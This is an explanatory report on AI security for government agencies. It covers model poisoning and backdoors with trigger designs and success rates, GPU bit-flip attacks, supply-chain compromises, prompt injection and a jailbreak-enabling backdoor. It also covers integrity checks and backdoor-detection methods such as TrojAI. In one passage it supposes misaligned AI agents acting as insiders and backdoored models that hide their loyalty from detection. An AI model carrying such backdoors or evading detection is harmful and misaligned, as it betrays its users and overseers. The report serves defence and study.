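# Detecting attacks on AI systems and AI-made disinformation: the capabilities security agencies need

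## What has to be protected, and from whom

AI security is the work of stopping people from stealing, disabling or secretly altering AI systems. Governments have taken it up because they now rely on these systems for intelligence analysis, logistics, software and much of their office work. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, cites a survey in which 64% of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. It also reports that the potential value of the Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. Agencies mostly buy these systems from companies, so they depend on development work they did not see. A related task is to detect the false pictures, recordings and texts that adversaries make with AI, and the campaigns that spread them.

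The core of an AI system is a model, which consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model's outputs fit the examples in its training data. Nobody writes the weights by hand, which causes much of the difficulty in this field.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence agency, runs a centre for defending such systems. The NSA describes the centre's aim as protecting them from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing" (*Super Intelligence Security Center*). The centre's name reflects an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, which tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order keeps the existing legal definition of AI, so the new name implies no level of ability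 (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026).

### The parts an attacker can corrupt

*Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (New Zealand's NCSC, 2026), joint guidance from agencies in eight countries, divides an AI system's supply chain into data, models, software, hardware and outside services. A system in use also has documents it looks up, instructions from its operator and, increasingly, tools. Each of these gives an attacker a different way in.

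Training data is the part most open to strangers, because developers collect so much of it from the public internet. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to Banerjee and Aarne, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on that material, and the planted text later let users bypass the model's safety guardrails, although Pliny had needed no access to DeepSeek's machines.

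An attacker who can reach the weights may swap the whole file for a poisoned one or change single numbers inside it. *GPUHammer*, a 2025 paper from the University of Toronto, describes changing single weights in the memory of a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models. The attack uses a weakness called Rowhammer. A program reads one row of memory cells so rapidly that charge leaks from the neighbouring row, flipping a stored 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. The attack targets the most significant bit of a weight's exponent. In the standard 16-bit number format, flipping that bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 65,536. SecurityWeek reported that one such flip cut an image-recognition model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%.

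NVIDIA, which makes the chips, advised customers to switch on error correction, which repairs single flipped bits and detects double ones. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) hammered the target rows harder than the decoy rows used to evade the chip's built-in defences. With error correction off, they produced 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four workstation cards, compared with 16 in the earlier attack. With it on, they could still crash one card about once an hour, and they also showed how an ordinary user could gain full control of the machine. The attacker must already be able to run a program on the same card, which is a real possibility on a shared cloud machine but much less likely on a locked-down government network.

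The software around a model is an easier target. LiteLLM is a free library that programs use to call AI models. A group called TeamPCP got malicious code into it by first compromising Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's build process installed automatically. The malicious versions of LiteLLM stayed online for 40 minutes. The number in the title of SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) comes from the security firm CloudSEK, which reconstructed who was exposed but did not confirm each case.

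A model's instructions also need protection, because anyone who can edit them can change its behaviour without altering its weights. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began producing theories about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the instructions that come before every conversation, and admitted that someone had got round its review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). SpaceDaily reported that the company then promised to publish its prompts and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

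Many systems also use retrieval, which means they look up documents while answering. Suppose an analyst asks for a summary of a folder of captured files, and one file contains invisible text that instructs the model to leave out a certain company. The model may follow that instruction. This attack is usually called prompt injection, and New Zealand's NCSC describes the fault as the model treating part of its data as an instruction.

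Tools turn a model into an agent that can browse the web, run commands or change files. Anyone who takes over the tools can do the same. In May 2026, LiteLLM's developers accidentally published the master key to the internal tool they used to run their own AI agents. They took the file down but never revoked the key. In October, an attacker used the key to take control of all the project's code repositories and released a version that stole login credentials, as Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. The malicious version was online for about two hours, and users downloaded it about 49,000 times.

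### Integrity, and why its loss is hard to see

Information security has long aimed to protect confidentiality, availability and integrity. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, so stealing a model's weights breaches it. Availability means that the system works when people need it, so an attack that knocks a data centre offline breaches it. Integrity means that nobody has made secret or unauthorised changes to a model, its data or the machines it runs on.

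*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the catalogue of attacks published by the US standards institute NIST, defines integrity violations more broadly. It counts any deliberate interference that makes a system produce the outputs an attacker wants, including tricks on an unaltered model, such as a doctored stop sign that a vision system reads as a speed limit. Under the narrower definition, the vision system still has its integrity. An attacker can therefore fool a model even after an agency has verified that nobody altered it.

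Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity gets the least attention of the three. Outages cost companies money, so market incentives are enough to protect availability, and the research organisation RAND has written a detailed framework for protecting model weights from theft. They find nothing equivalent for integrity. That slightly overstates the gap, since the NIST catalogue maps the attacks and the eight-country guidance lists countermeasures. But neither sets graded security levels that an agency could require of a supplier.

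The deeper problem is that engineers cannot read a model the way they read a program. Someone who tampers with ordinary software has to change its code. The change may go unnoticed for a while, as LiteLLM's users found, but an engineer who looks at it can see what the program will do. Comparing two versions of a model's weights shows only that some numbers differ. If the training data was poisoned, there may be no clean version to compare against, because the model learned the bad behaviour along with everything else. A matching digital fingerprint proves that a file is the one its publisher released, but it cannot rule out tampering before release.

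Some tampering leaves traces. Banerjee and Aarne point out that setting weights to zero is obvious, and that adding random noise causes a sudden jump in error against the developer's saved records. This second check helps the developer more than the customer, who seldom has those records. Vassilev and colleagues note that the widely used machine-learning methods also lack the kind of formal security proofs, valid under stated conditions, that modern cryptography often rests on. Most defences are therefore adopted because they seem to work, and they may fail against the next attack.

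### Sabotage and subversion

The attacker's goal affects how hard the damage is to find. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model less accurate, less reliable or slower, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. The single flipped bit in *GPUHammer* is sabotage, and any routine accuracy test would catch a fall in accuracy to 0.1%. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that states have much reason to sabotage models yet, but expect that to change as AI becomes central to weapons. They cite Stuxnet, the malware that damaged nuclear equipment, as a precedent.

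Subversion comes in three grades. The mildest is a systematic slant, for example in favour of the Chinese Communist Party. If the slant is broad, an evaluator can find it by asking many questions on sensitive topics, but a slant limited to a single border dispute would escape a test with no questions about it. Deciding what counts as neutral is harder than detecting a broad slant. Removing the slant is also harder, because developers can rarely trace it to particular training examples.

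A backdoor is more serious. The model behaves normally until it encounters a trigger, which may be a phrase, an image or a situation. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a military drone that passes all its trials and then fails to engage any target carrying a certain visual marker. An attacker can also require two triggers at once, such as an American codebase and the name of a particular company, so that the behaviour does not appear in the developer's tests. Such backdoors are already feasible, and poisoning experiments suggest that planting one takes surprisingly few documents.

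The most serious form is a lasting loyalty to the attacker that needs no trigger. A model with this loyalty would serve the attacker across many situations, choosing when to act and avoiding detection. The attacker might plant it with the same poisoned data that produces a simple backdoor, but the model would have to be more capable. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of the time lacked the necessary awareness and independence but might soon have them. Models have improved a great deal since then, so that judgement offers little reassurance now.

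### Who might do it

Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers. A state can break into a company's network, recruit an employee or compromise a supplier, and can keep at it for years. The main restraint is the diplomatic damage it would suffer if discovered.

An insider starts with access that a state would have to steal, and that access matters more at some stages of training a model than at others. The early stage, pre-training, draws heavily on public text, which an outsider can poison by publishing, without knowing whether the text will survive the developer's filters or have the intended effect. Later stages, together called post-training, use smaller and mostly private datasets. Poisoning those usually takes an insider, who can also study the filters and write data that passes them, although outsiders can poison user feedback by rating bad answers highly. Senior executives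 are a particular worry because they can often override the controls that apply to everyone else.

Terrorist groups can reach little beyond public data. Banerjee and Aarne also include, among the possible attackers, AI agents whose goals have diverged from their developers' intentions. Companies already use models to help write their code, and an agent working on its successor's training would have an insider's access.

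They leave out criminals, on the grounds that corrupting a model pays badly compared with ransomware or theft. That seems right for weights and training data, but not for the surrounding software. Both LiteLLM attacks harvested credentials, and within about four and a half hours of the October release the attacker was trying stolen Amazon logins to see which AI models they gave access to. The list also has no obvious place for Pliny, a lone outsider whose poisoning of DeepSeek R1 they give as an example of a real attack.

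An attacker who plants a backdoor through the training data must also get the trigger into the model's input later. An insider at the target can put a passphrase in a file the model will read. Without an insider, the attacker can choose a trigger that the target will supply in its ordinary work, such as a naming style that only federal contractors use.

### Attacks on AI and attacks made with AI

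Forged videos, cloned voices and networks of fake accounts are attacks that use AI to target people. An agency can face them even if its own AI models are working properly. Responding requires different skills from protecting models, such as judging whether a recording is genuine or whether a thousand accounts belong to one operator.

Attacks on AI systems and AI-made disinformation overlap on the public web. Developers collect training text there, and models with retrieval search it while answering, so an article written to mislead voters can also shape what a chatbot tells them. Some writers may intend this, but it can happen even when they don't. A tampered chatbot, in turn, passes false or slanted claims on to its users.

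### How to read a detector's results

Whether the suspect item is a model, a document or a video, an agency will often rely on a detector that is sometimes wrong. Two numbers describe its errors. The detection rate is the share of bad items that it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of good items that it flags. To work out how likely a given alarm is to be right, an analyst also needs the base rate, which is the share of all examined items that are bad.

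Take 1,000 models, of which 10 have backdoors, and a scanner with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Clean | about 50 | about 940 | 990 |
| Total | about 59 | about 941 | 1,000 |

Only 9 of the roughly 59 alarms are correct, or about 15%. The scanner is still useful, because a flagged model is about 15 times as likely to have a backdoor as one picked at random, and a model that passes has about a 0.1% chance of having one, down from 1%. But an agency that threw out every flagged model would discard five or six good ones for each bad one.

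With detection rate *d*, false alarm rate *f* and base rate *b*, the share of alarms that are right is *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)). When bad items are rare, the false alarm rate matters most. In the example, raising detection to 100% would lift the share only to about 17%, while cutting false alarms from 5% to 0.5% would lift it to about 65%. Running a second scanner with the original error rates on the flagged models would lift it to about 77% if the two scanners make unrelated mistakes, but would miss about two of the ten backdoors instead of one.

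Nobody knows what share of the models that agencies buy have backdoors, so it makes sense to do the calculation for several guesses. If 100 of the 1,000 models had backdoors, two in three alarms would be correct. If only one did, fewer than one in fifty would be.

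## Checking training data and model files before use

Comparing a model file with the publisher's release is one of the few checks in AI security that are almost never wrong. It takes minutes and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Checking the model's training data is far harder because there is so much of it and buyers rarely see it.

### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash or digest. The widely used SHA-256 function produces 256 bits, which engineers usually write as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same digest, while changing a single bit of a 300-gigabyte model gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same SHA-256 digest, so if two digests match, an engineer can treat the files as identical.

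An attacker who can replace a model on a download page can usually also replace the digest printed beside it, so the two will still match. Digital signatures address this weakness. The publisher keeps a private key secret and distributes a matching public key. Software uses the private key and the file's digest to produce a signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the file, but only the holder of the private key can make one. To pass off a replaced file as genuine, the attacker must then steal the private key or trick the customer into accepting a false public key.

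The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance with the FBI, the US cyber defence agency CISA and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, recommends the same tools for training data. The owner signs the original dataset, and anyone who later changes it signs the new version. The guidance also recommends quantum-resistant signatures, because a powerful enough quantum computer could forge the signatures in common use today.

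### Manifests and inventories

A large model arrives as many files, including weights split into pieces called shards, settings, a vocabulary and sometimes program code. The publisher signs a manifest that lists every file with its digest. Before loading the model, the customer's software checks the signature, recomputes each digest, and stops if a file is missing, altered or not on the list.

An experiment from September 2026 shows why the list has to be complete. Some new models store part of what they have learned in a large lookup table beside the main network. Short runs of words in the input select rows of the table, and a small group of "fusion" weights controls how those rows feed into the model's calculations. In *BADENGRAM*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a publicly downloadable Chinese model with 176 billion weights. They changed only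 the fusion weights, which make up 0.019% of the total.

They trained one altered version of the model for each of two sets of harmful requests. They put each request inside a standard jailbreak, a prompt meant to get past the model's safety rules. When the requests included the trigger, a meaningless code, the altered models complied with 47.8% of one set and 64.0% of the other. Without the trigger, they complied with 0.9% and 0%. One altered model also answered 84 of 100 ordinary factual questions correctly, compared with 87 for the original, a gap too small for a routine test to detect.

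When Fogel and colleagues compared the whole model with a signed manifest, their software accepted the original, rejected the altered copy and flagged exactly the six blocks of weights they had changed. Hashing only the main network and the lookup table would have missed those changes. Some designs let operators store the table apart from the main weights, in ordinary cloud storage that more people can write to. The manifest then also has to record which version of the network the table belongs to. It should cover small files too, because the same team had earlier hidden a backdoor in a chat template, the short text that lays out a conversation for the model.

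An inventory of components, often called a bill of materials, covers more than a manifest. It lists what the supplier used to build the system, including the base model, the datasets, the software libraries and their versions, and where each came from. It is most useful when someone discovers a problem in one of those components. When the poisoned releases of LiteLLM came out, for example, an agency with good inventories could have searched them for the affected versions instead of asking every team.

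Names and version numbers are not enough to identify a package. Smith and Ingram (2025) describe a case from late 2022 in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*. Test builds of PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, relied on a package called torchtriton. An attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name to the main public index, and the standard installer chose it over the real one. The malicious package collected usernames, system settings and files from people's home directories. An inventory that listed "torchtriton" would have looked correct, but a digest recorded next to the name would have exposed the switch.

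### Files that run code

Some model files can run malicious code as soon as someone opens them. Pickle, an old storage format for the Python programming language, saves an object as a series of instructions for rebuilding it. Those instructions can call almost any function available to Python, including ones that download and start other programs. Smith and Ingram of Sandia National Laboratories report that more than 100 malicious models exploiting this weakness turned up in early 2024 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. More turned up a year later, although the problem was well known in the field by then.

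The Keras library has a similar fault. A Keras model can contain small custom steps, called Lambda layers, which the library stores as runnable code. Newer versions have a safe mode that blocks them. According to Smith and Ingram, an attacker can bypass this mode by supplying a file in an older version's format, which Keras still loads without the protection.

Files in formats such as safetensors cannot run code when loaded because they hold only numbers and their labels. But some models come with their own Python code, which the loading software runs if the user switches on an option called "trust_remote_code". The security firm HiddenLayer listed that option among the risks of running DeepSeek-R1 on one's own machines. It is sensible to refuse formats that can run code where possible, enforce safe loading, and open anything new on an isolated machine first. These precautions protect the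 computer but not the model's behaviour, since a backdoor like the one in *BADENGRAM* consists entirely of numbers.

Agencies often shrink a model before using it by storing each weight with fewer bits. The publisher's signature does not cover the smaller file, so the agency should do the conversion itself, from a verified original, and sign the result. Smith and Ingram also cite attacks in which rounding the weights triggers bad behaviour that did not appear when the full-size model was tested. The agency therefore has to test the version it will run.

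### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that the holder of a certain key published the file, but the publisher may have signed something harmful without knowing it. Fogel and colleagues say their check cannot catch a model that was already malicious when its maker signed it, a break-in at the system that builds or signs releases, or a change made in memory after the check. In the LiteLLM break-in, for example, the malicious versions came out through the project's own channels, so a signature that those channels added automatically would have been genuine.

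Detecting changes in memory, such as the flipped bits in *GPUHammer*, requires repeated checks. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that operators regularly compare the running model with the reference digest, ideally through a hardware-protected channel. During training, there is no fixed version to compare with because the weights change at every step. A full record of every step would help an investigator later, but Banerjee and Aarne expect it to need an impractical amount of storage.

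The agency depends on what the developer knows about any poisoning that happened before the files were signed. The NSA's guidance says customers should strongly consider requiring a formal certificate that the training data contained no known compromised material. Such a certificate is worth having because it gives the developer a reason to check the data, though it cannot cover poisoning that nobody has found.

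### How poison gets into training data

An attacker can usually poison an AI system without breaking in, by leaving bad material where its developers will pick it up. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, describes how developers take in such material when they scrape the web, reuse public datasets, have outsiders label examples, build on other people's models, or connect their systems to documents for retrieval. Ordinary propaganda works only on people who see it, but a poisoned model can influence users who never see the original text.

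Two of Hershkovitz's four main cases involve real manipulation. Users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse in 2016, and the Russian-linked Pravda network has placed articles where AI developers may collect them. The other two are research demonstrations, one on data for dosing the blood thinner warfarin and one on web datasets. The work on web datasets is more worrying because it showed how cheap the attack could be.

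Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. Some of the addresses are on expired domains, which anyone can buy and use to put different pictures at the old addresses. The developer then gets a different picture from the one the list's compiler saw, which is why researchers call this split-view poisoning. The NSA estimates that an effective attack usually costs about $1,000, but as little as $60 for some datasets. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of such threats, reports that $60 buys control of about 0.01% of the LAION-400M dataset, or some 40,000 pictures.

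The remedy is also cheap. Whoever compiles the list publishes a digest of every item, and developers discard any download that does not match. The NSA also wants compilers to periodically download the items on their own lists and inspect or drop any that have changed. But a digest cannot distinguish an attack from a harmless edit, so strict checking also discards pictures that a website has merely resized, and the losses grow as the list ages. Digests also don't help if a picture was already poisoned when the compiler first saw it.

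Frontrunning exploits sites that anyone can edit. Wikipedia publishes a copy of its content twice a month, at known times. An attacker who edits articles just before Wikipedia makes the copy can get the changes into it, even if volunteers undo them an hour later. According to the NSA's guidance, an attacker could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. The guidance recommends that sites make their copies at random times or over a longer period, and that developers use only copies that a trusted party has verified.

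Wikipedia is a tiny part of a language model's training data, and volunteers don't monitor most of the rest. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) examined the comment sections of ordinary websites. They took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers use heavily, and replaced comments in their own copies with planted text. They then ran the pages through the processing steps used for a real training set.

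| Step | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and blocked sites | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All steps together | 0.13% |

At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 documents in the training data has to try about 190,000 pages. An attacker who selects pages with comment sections in advance needs only about 6,300. Graf and colleagues never posted on live sites, so their estimate doesn't account for the moderators and spam filters that would delete some of the comments. They also tried online advertisements, which are useless to an attacker because the crawler does not save their text.

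### How many poisoned documents an attack needs

Earlier researchers assumed that to poison a model, an attacker had to control a fixed share of its training data, such as 0.1%, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the AI company Anthropic.

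The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (another name for weights). The researchers trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained some of the smaller models on half or double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text at random positions. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. They trained three models for each combination of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents.

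The attack was meant to make the model write normally until it met the trigger, then produce gibberish. The researchers measured this by perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is, which is low for ordinary prose and high for random words. A rise of 50 after the trigger already meant noticeably broken text. The attack did not work with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents were about equally effective across model sizes, although they made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and only 0.00016% of the largest model's.

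Souly and colleagues also tested other behaviours. They taught a half-trained model of 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share. They then fine-tuned a finished chat model (trained it further on a small dataset) to obey harmful requests when the trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. A long period of further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, which is encouraging for defenders.

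The backdoors that Souly and colleagues tested made models produce nonsense, which is about the simplest thing an attacker could want. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the experiment does not show that 250 documents could make a leading model leak data, and that leading models have many more than 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoors would survive post-training.

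In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied both the harder behaviour and whether a backdoor survives post-training. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters to carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer, and poisoned only the pre-training data. The backdoor made the agent download a script from the attacker's server and run it, so the attacker could change what the script did at any time.

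The backdoor survived, and when 0.1% of the text (about 500,000 documents) was poisoned, the largest model issued the malicious command on 92.7% of the prompts that contained the trigger. The trigger was any file path containing "anthropic", which the victim's own request would supply. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the figure was 10.5%. For both figures, a prompt counted as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. That is a fair measure for an attacker who gets many chances, but it overstates how reliable the backdoor is.

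Hu and colleagues then reduced the number of poisoned documents to 2,500. The rare symbols still worked on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. They did not test so few documents with the file paths, which had been far more effective triggers, so the number needed for a dangerous backdoor is still unknown and may be thousands or hundreds of thousands. A state could produce either, but the figure of 250 should not be quoted as if it applied to every attack.

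The effect of model size is also unclear, though most of the evidence suggests that larger models are easier to poison. Hu and colleagues found that the same amount of poison had a success rate of 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports a similar trend for adapters, which are small add-on files that adjust an existing model. A model of 7 billion parameters needed fewer poisoned examples than one of 1.5 billion. Banerjee and Aarne cite tests on 24 models in which the larger ones also learned bad behaviour faster.

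Graf and colleagues found the opposite for a different kind of poison. They planted a general preference for one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus, with no trigger. After ordinary chat training, their smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and one ten times larger kept less than 15%, possibly because a general preference is active during chat training and can be corrected, whereas a backdoor stays dormant. Timing may also matter, since *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that a model's sensitivity to poison changes during training.

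### The DeepSeek R1 case

The best-known example of a company's model supposedly poisoned in the wild involves text that Pliny the Liberator planted on GitHub, in a public collection of jailbreaks for more than 25 models. The claim comes from *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025), a blog post for 0din, which pays people to report weaknesses in AI models. In early 2025, someone asked DeepSeek's R1 to research what Pliny says about "liberating" models and then to liberate itself. R1 dropped its safety rules, reportedly without internet access. Figueroa concluded that it must have learned how from the collection during training.

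Banerjee and Aarne present this as an established attack, but their only source is the blog post, and its evidence is thin. The post doesn't describe trying an invented name in place of Pliny's, comparing R1 with a model trained before the collection existed, or examining DeepSeek's training data. R1 was also easy to jailbreak by other means. Dyos (2025), in *Researchers say they had a '100% attack success rate' on jailbreak attempts*, reported a test in which every attempt succeeded, and HiddenLayer judged the model less secure than its modern rivals. A request to "liberate yourself" might therefore have worked on R1 with any name in it.

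In a similar stunt, Pliny got Qwen 2.5-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to recite obscene lyrics, and said openly that its search tool had fetched text planted online months before. A researcher interviewed by The Stack classed this as prompt injection, which requires no poisoned training data. If R1 really was offline, fetched text does not explain its output.

R1's training data may well have included Pliny's collection, since developers scrape GitHub, but nobody has shown that this caused the failure. The controlled experiments give agencies better evidence of the danger.

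### Finding a few documents among millions

Suppose a developer has 200 million documents, of which 250 are poisoned. If inspectors read *n* documents at random, their chance of seeing at least one poisoned document is 1 − (1 − 250/200,000,000)^*n*. For 100,000 documents, the chance is about 12%. To reach 95%, they have to read about 2.4 million. At a minute per document, that is 40,000 hours of work, or 20 people for a year.

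Attacks that need more documents are easier to catch this way:

| Poisoned documents among 200 million | Chance of seeing one in a sample of 100,000 | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 12% | 2.4 million |
| 2,500 | 71% | 240,000 |
| 500,000 | nearly 100% | 1,200 |

The calculation assumes that inspectors recognise poison when they see it, so the last row is less reassuring than it looks. Its 500,000 documents are roughly what Hu and colleagues used for their strongest backdoor. One of theirs was a programmer's note about a routine repair, which mentioned in passing that a certain file path now triggers an installation command. Most readers would take it for ordinary technical text. If inspectors recognise only half of the poisoned documents, they have to read twice as many documents in total.

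A sample of 2.4 million documents would contain, on average, three of the 250 poisoned ones, and the inspectors would then have to search the whole collection for others like them. This is easy with the gibberish attack, since every poisoned document contains the same trigger, but much harder when each one uses different words.

Automatic filters can examine every document, but they have to be extremely accurate. Banerjee and Aarne consider a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned documents. An attacker can get 250 past it by planting 250,000. For a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, that is about 0.0004% of the text if the documents are as long as those of Souly and colleagues. This assumes that the filter misses documents at random. Some developers publish their filters, so an attacker can test different styles of poison in advance and plant only documents in a style that passes.

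False alarms are less of a problem here than in choosing between models. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the filter would throw out 200,000 good documents along with the 250 bad ones. Only about one flagged document in 800 would be poisoned, but a developer can usually do without a thousandth of the text. At a rate of 10%, the filter would throw out 20 million good documents, and the model would probably perform worse. Banerjee and Aarne say that many filters that do well in small trials discard too much at full scale.

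Hu and colleagues compared two forms of poisoned data, fake conversations that demonstrated the malicious behaviour and ordinary prose that stated the rule. A filter can look for the conversation format, but the prose has few distinctive features to detect. The prose was also far more effective, with a success rate of 92.7% for the file-path trigger, compared with 3.2% for the conversations.

Some developers use a model to rewrite web text before training. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims, as would be expected, since a good rewrite keeps the meaning.

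Deduplication, which removes repeated documents, stops an attacker who posts the same page thousands of times. It made no difference to the planted comments, probably because each one was on a different page. It also would not have stopped Hu and colleagues, who had a model write their documents on 10,000 topics in up to 50 styles so that few would be alike.

Developers can also keep records of where their data came from, which let them favour trusted sources and remove everything from a source that turns out to be bad. The NSA recommends a signed log in which people can add entries but not alter old ones, showing where each item came from and what anyone did to it afterwards. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, the developer should stop and audit it. But a record of where a text came from cannot show that its author was honest, since a comment planted on a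 respected newspaper's site carries the newspaper's address.

Developers increasingly use text written by other models, and records matter most for this kind of data. Banerjee and Aarne describe an effect called subliminal learning, in which a model passes a trait to another model through data unrelated to the trait. It works when both models descend from the same base model. Because neither human review nor filtering would reveal a problem with such data, Banerjee and Aarne advise developers to record which model produced each item. They also suggest occasionally planting known bad samples, because a filter that suddenly lets them through may have been sabotaged.

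An agency that buys a finished model can do none of this for the pre-training data. It has to rely on the supplier's records and certificates, and then look for backdoors in the model itself. It does control its own fine-tuning data, which can be small enough to read in full. At a minute each, one person can read 10,000 examples in about a month. Reading all of them is worthwhile because, if ten are poisoned, a random sample of 2,600 has a 5% chance of missing all ten.

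## Searching a model for hidden backdoors

To scan a finished model for backdoors, an analyst has to find something suspicious among millions or billions of weights without knowing what triggers the backdoor or what it does. The largest public attempt by an intelligence body to solve this problem is TrojAI, which the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) started in 2020. IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, calls a backdoor a Trojan, hence the programme's name. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes the work of four groups of research teams in test rounds from June 2020 to late 2024.

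TrojAI concentrated on the position most agencies are in, with a finished model and little or no knowledge of its training data.

### How TrojAI tested its detectors

NIST and its partners built 19,264 models for the programme and planted backdoors in about half of them. The smallest were malware detectors with a few layers, and the largest were language models with up to 9 billion weights. Each round of testing covered one kind of model. The testers published some of the round's models, with labels showing which had backdoors, so that teams could develop their detectors. They withheld others as a test set. In most rounds they also withheld a second set, to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the first through repeated attempts.

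Each team packed its detector into a self-contained file and sent it to NIST, which ran it on the sealed models using a machine cut off from any network. The detector gave each model a probability of having a backdoor. A public leaderboard showed the scores, and outside researchers could also enter. The teams never handled the sealed models, so they couldn't study them by hand. This mattered because IARPA wanted detectors that work automatically.

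At first, the main score was cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the detector gave to the correct answer for each model, so lower is better. A detector that always gives 50% scores 0.69, and the target for early rounds was half of that. Confident mistakes raise the score sharply. A detector that gives a clean model a 99% chance of having a backdoor scores 4.6 on that model, while one that gives it a 90% chance scores 2.3, although a buyer would wrongly reject the model in both cases. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities to avoid such penalties, so the programme switched to a measure called AUC.

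AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. AUC is a fair way to rank detectors, but a high AUC can make a detector seem more useful than it is, because an agency must choose a threshold above which it rejects a model. Suppose the scores of clean and backdoored models follow two bell curves of equal width, and the agency accepts false alarms on 5% of clean models. A detector with an AUC of 0.90 then catches about 57% of backdoored models. At 0.95 it catches about 75%, and at 0.98 about 90%. Backdoors are also presumably much rarer among the models agencies buy than in TrojAI's test sets, so a larger share of alarms would be false in practice.

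### Weight analysis

Weight analysis looks for traces of a backdoor in the weights, without running the model. It works in four steps:

1. Collect reference models of the same kind as the suspect, some clean and some with known backdoors.
2. For each layer of each model, compute a set of features, such as the smallest, largest and average weight, how widely the weights spread, and the layer's singular values, which measure how strongly it amplifies signals in different directions.
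3. Train an ordinary classifier to tell the clean reference models from the backdoored ones by these features.
4. Compute the same features for the suspect model and let the classifier estimate the probability of a backdoor.

A team from the University of California San Diego found a simple example of such a trace in image classifiers, where the last layer has one row of weights for each possible answer. If a trigger is meant to make the classifier label every picture a "speed limit" sign, the "speed limit" row has to respond to a much wider range of pictures than the other rows. That row therefore tends to have unusually large positive weights, which a standard statistical test for outliers can detect.

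The order of the units inside a network is arbitrary, so two networks can behave identically but store their weights in different orders. Comparing such networks position by position is meaningless. One team sorted the weights by size before comparing them. For models trained from random starting points, this raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on a digit-reading task and from 0.44 to 0.90 on traffic signs. For models fine-tuned from a shared original, whose units were already in the same order, sorting discarded useful information and cut one AUC from 1.00 to 0.80.

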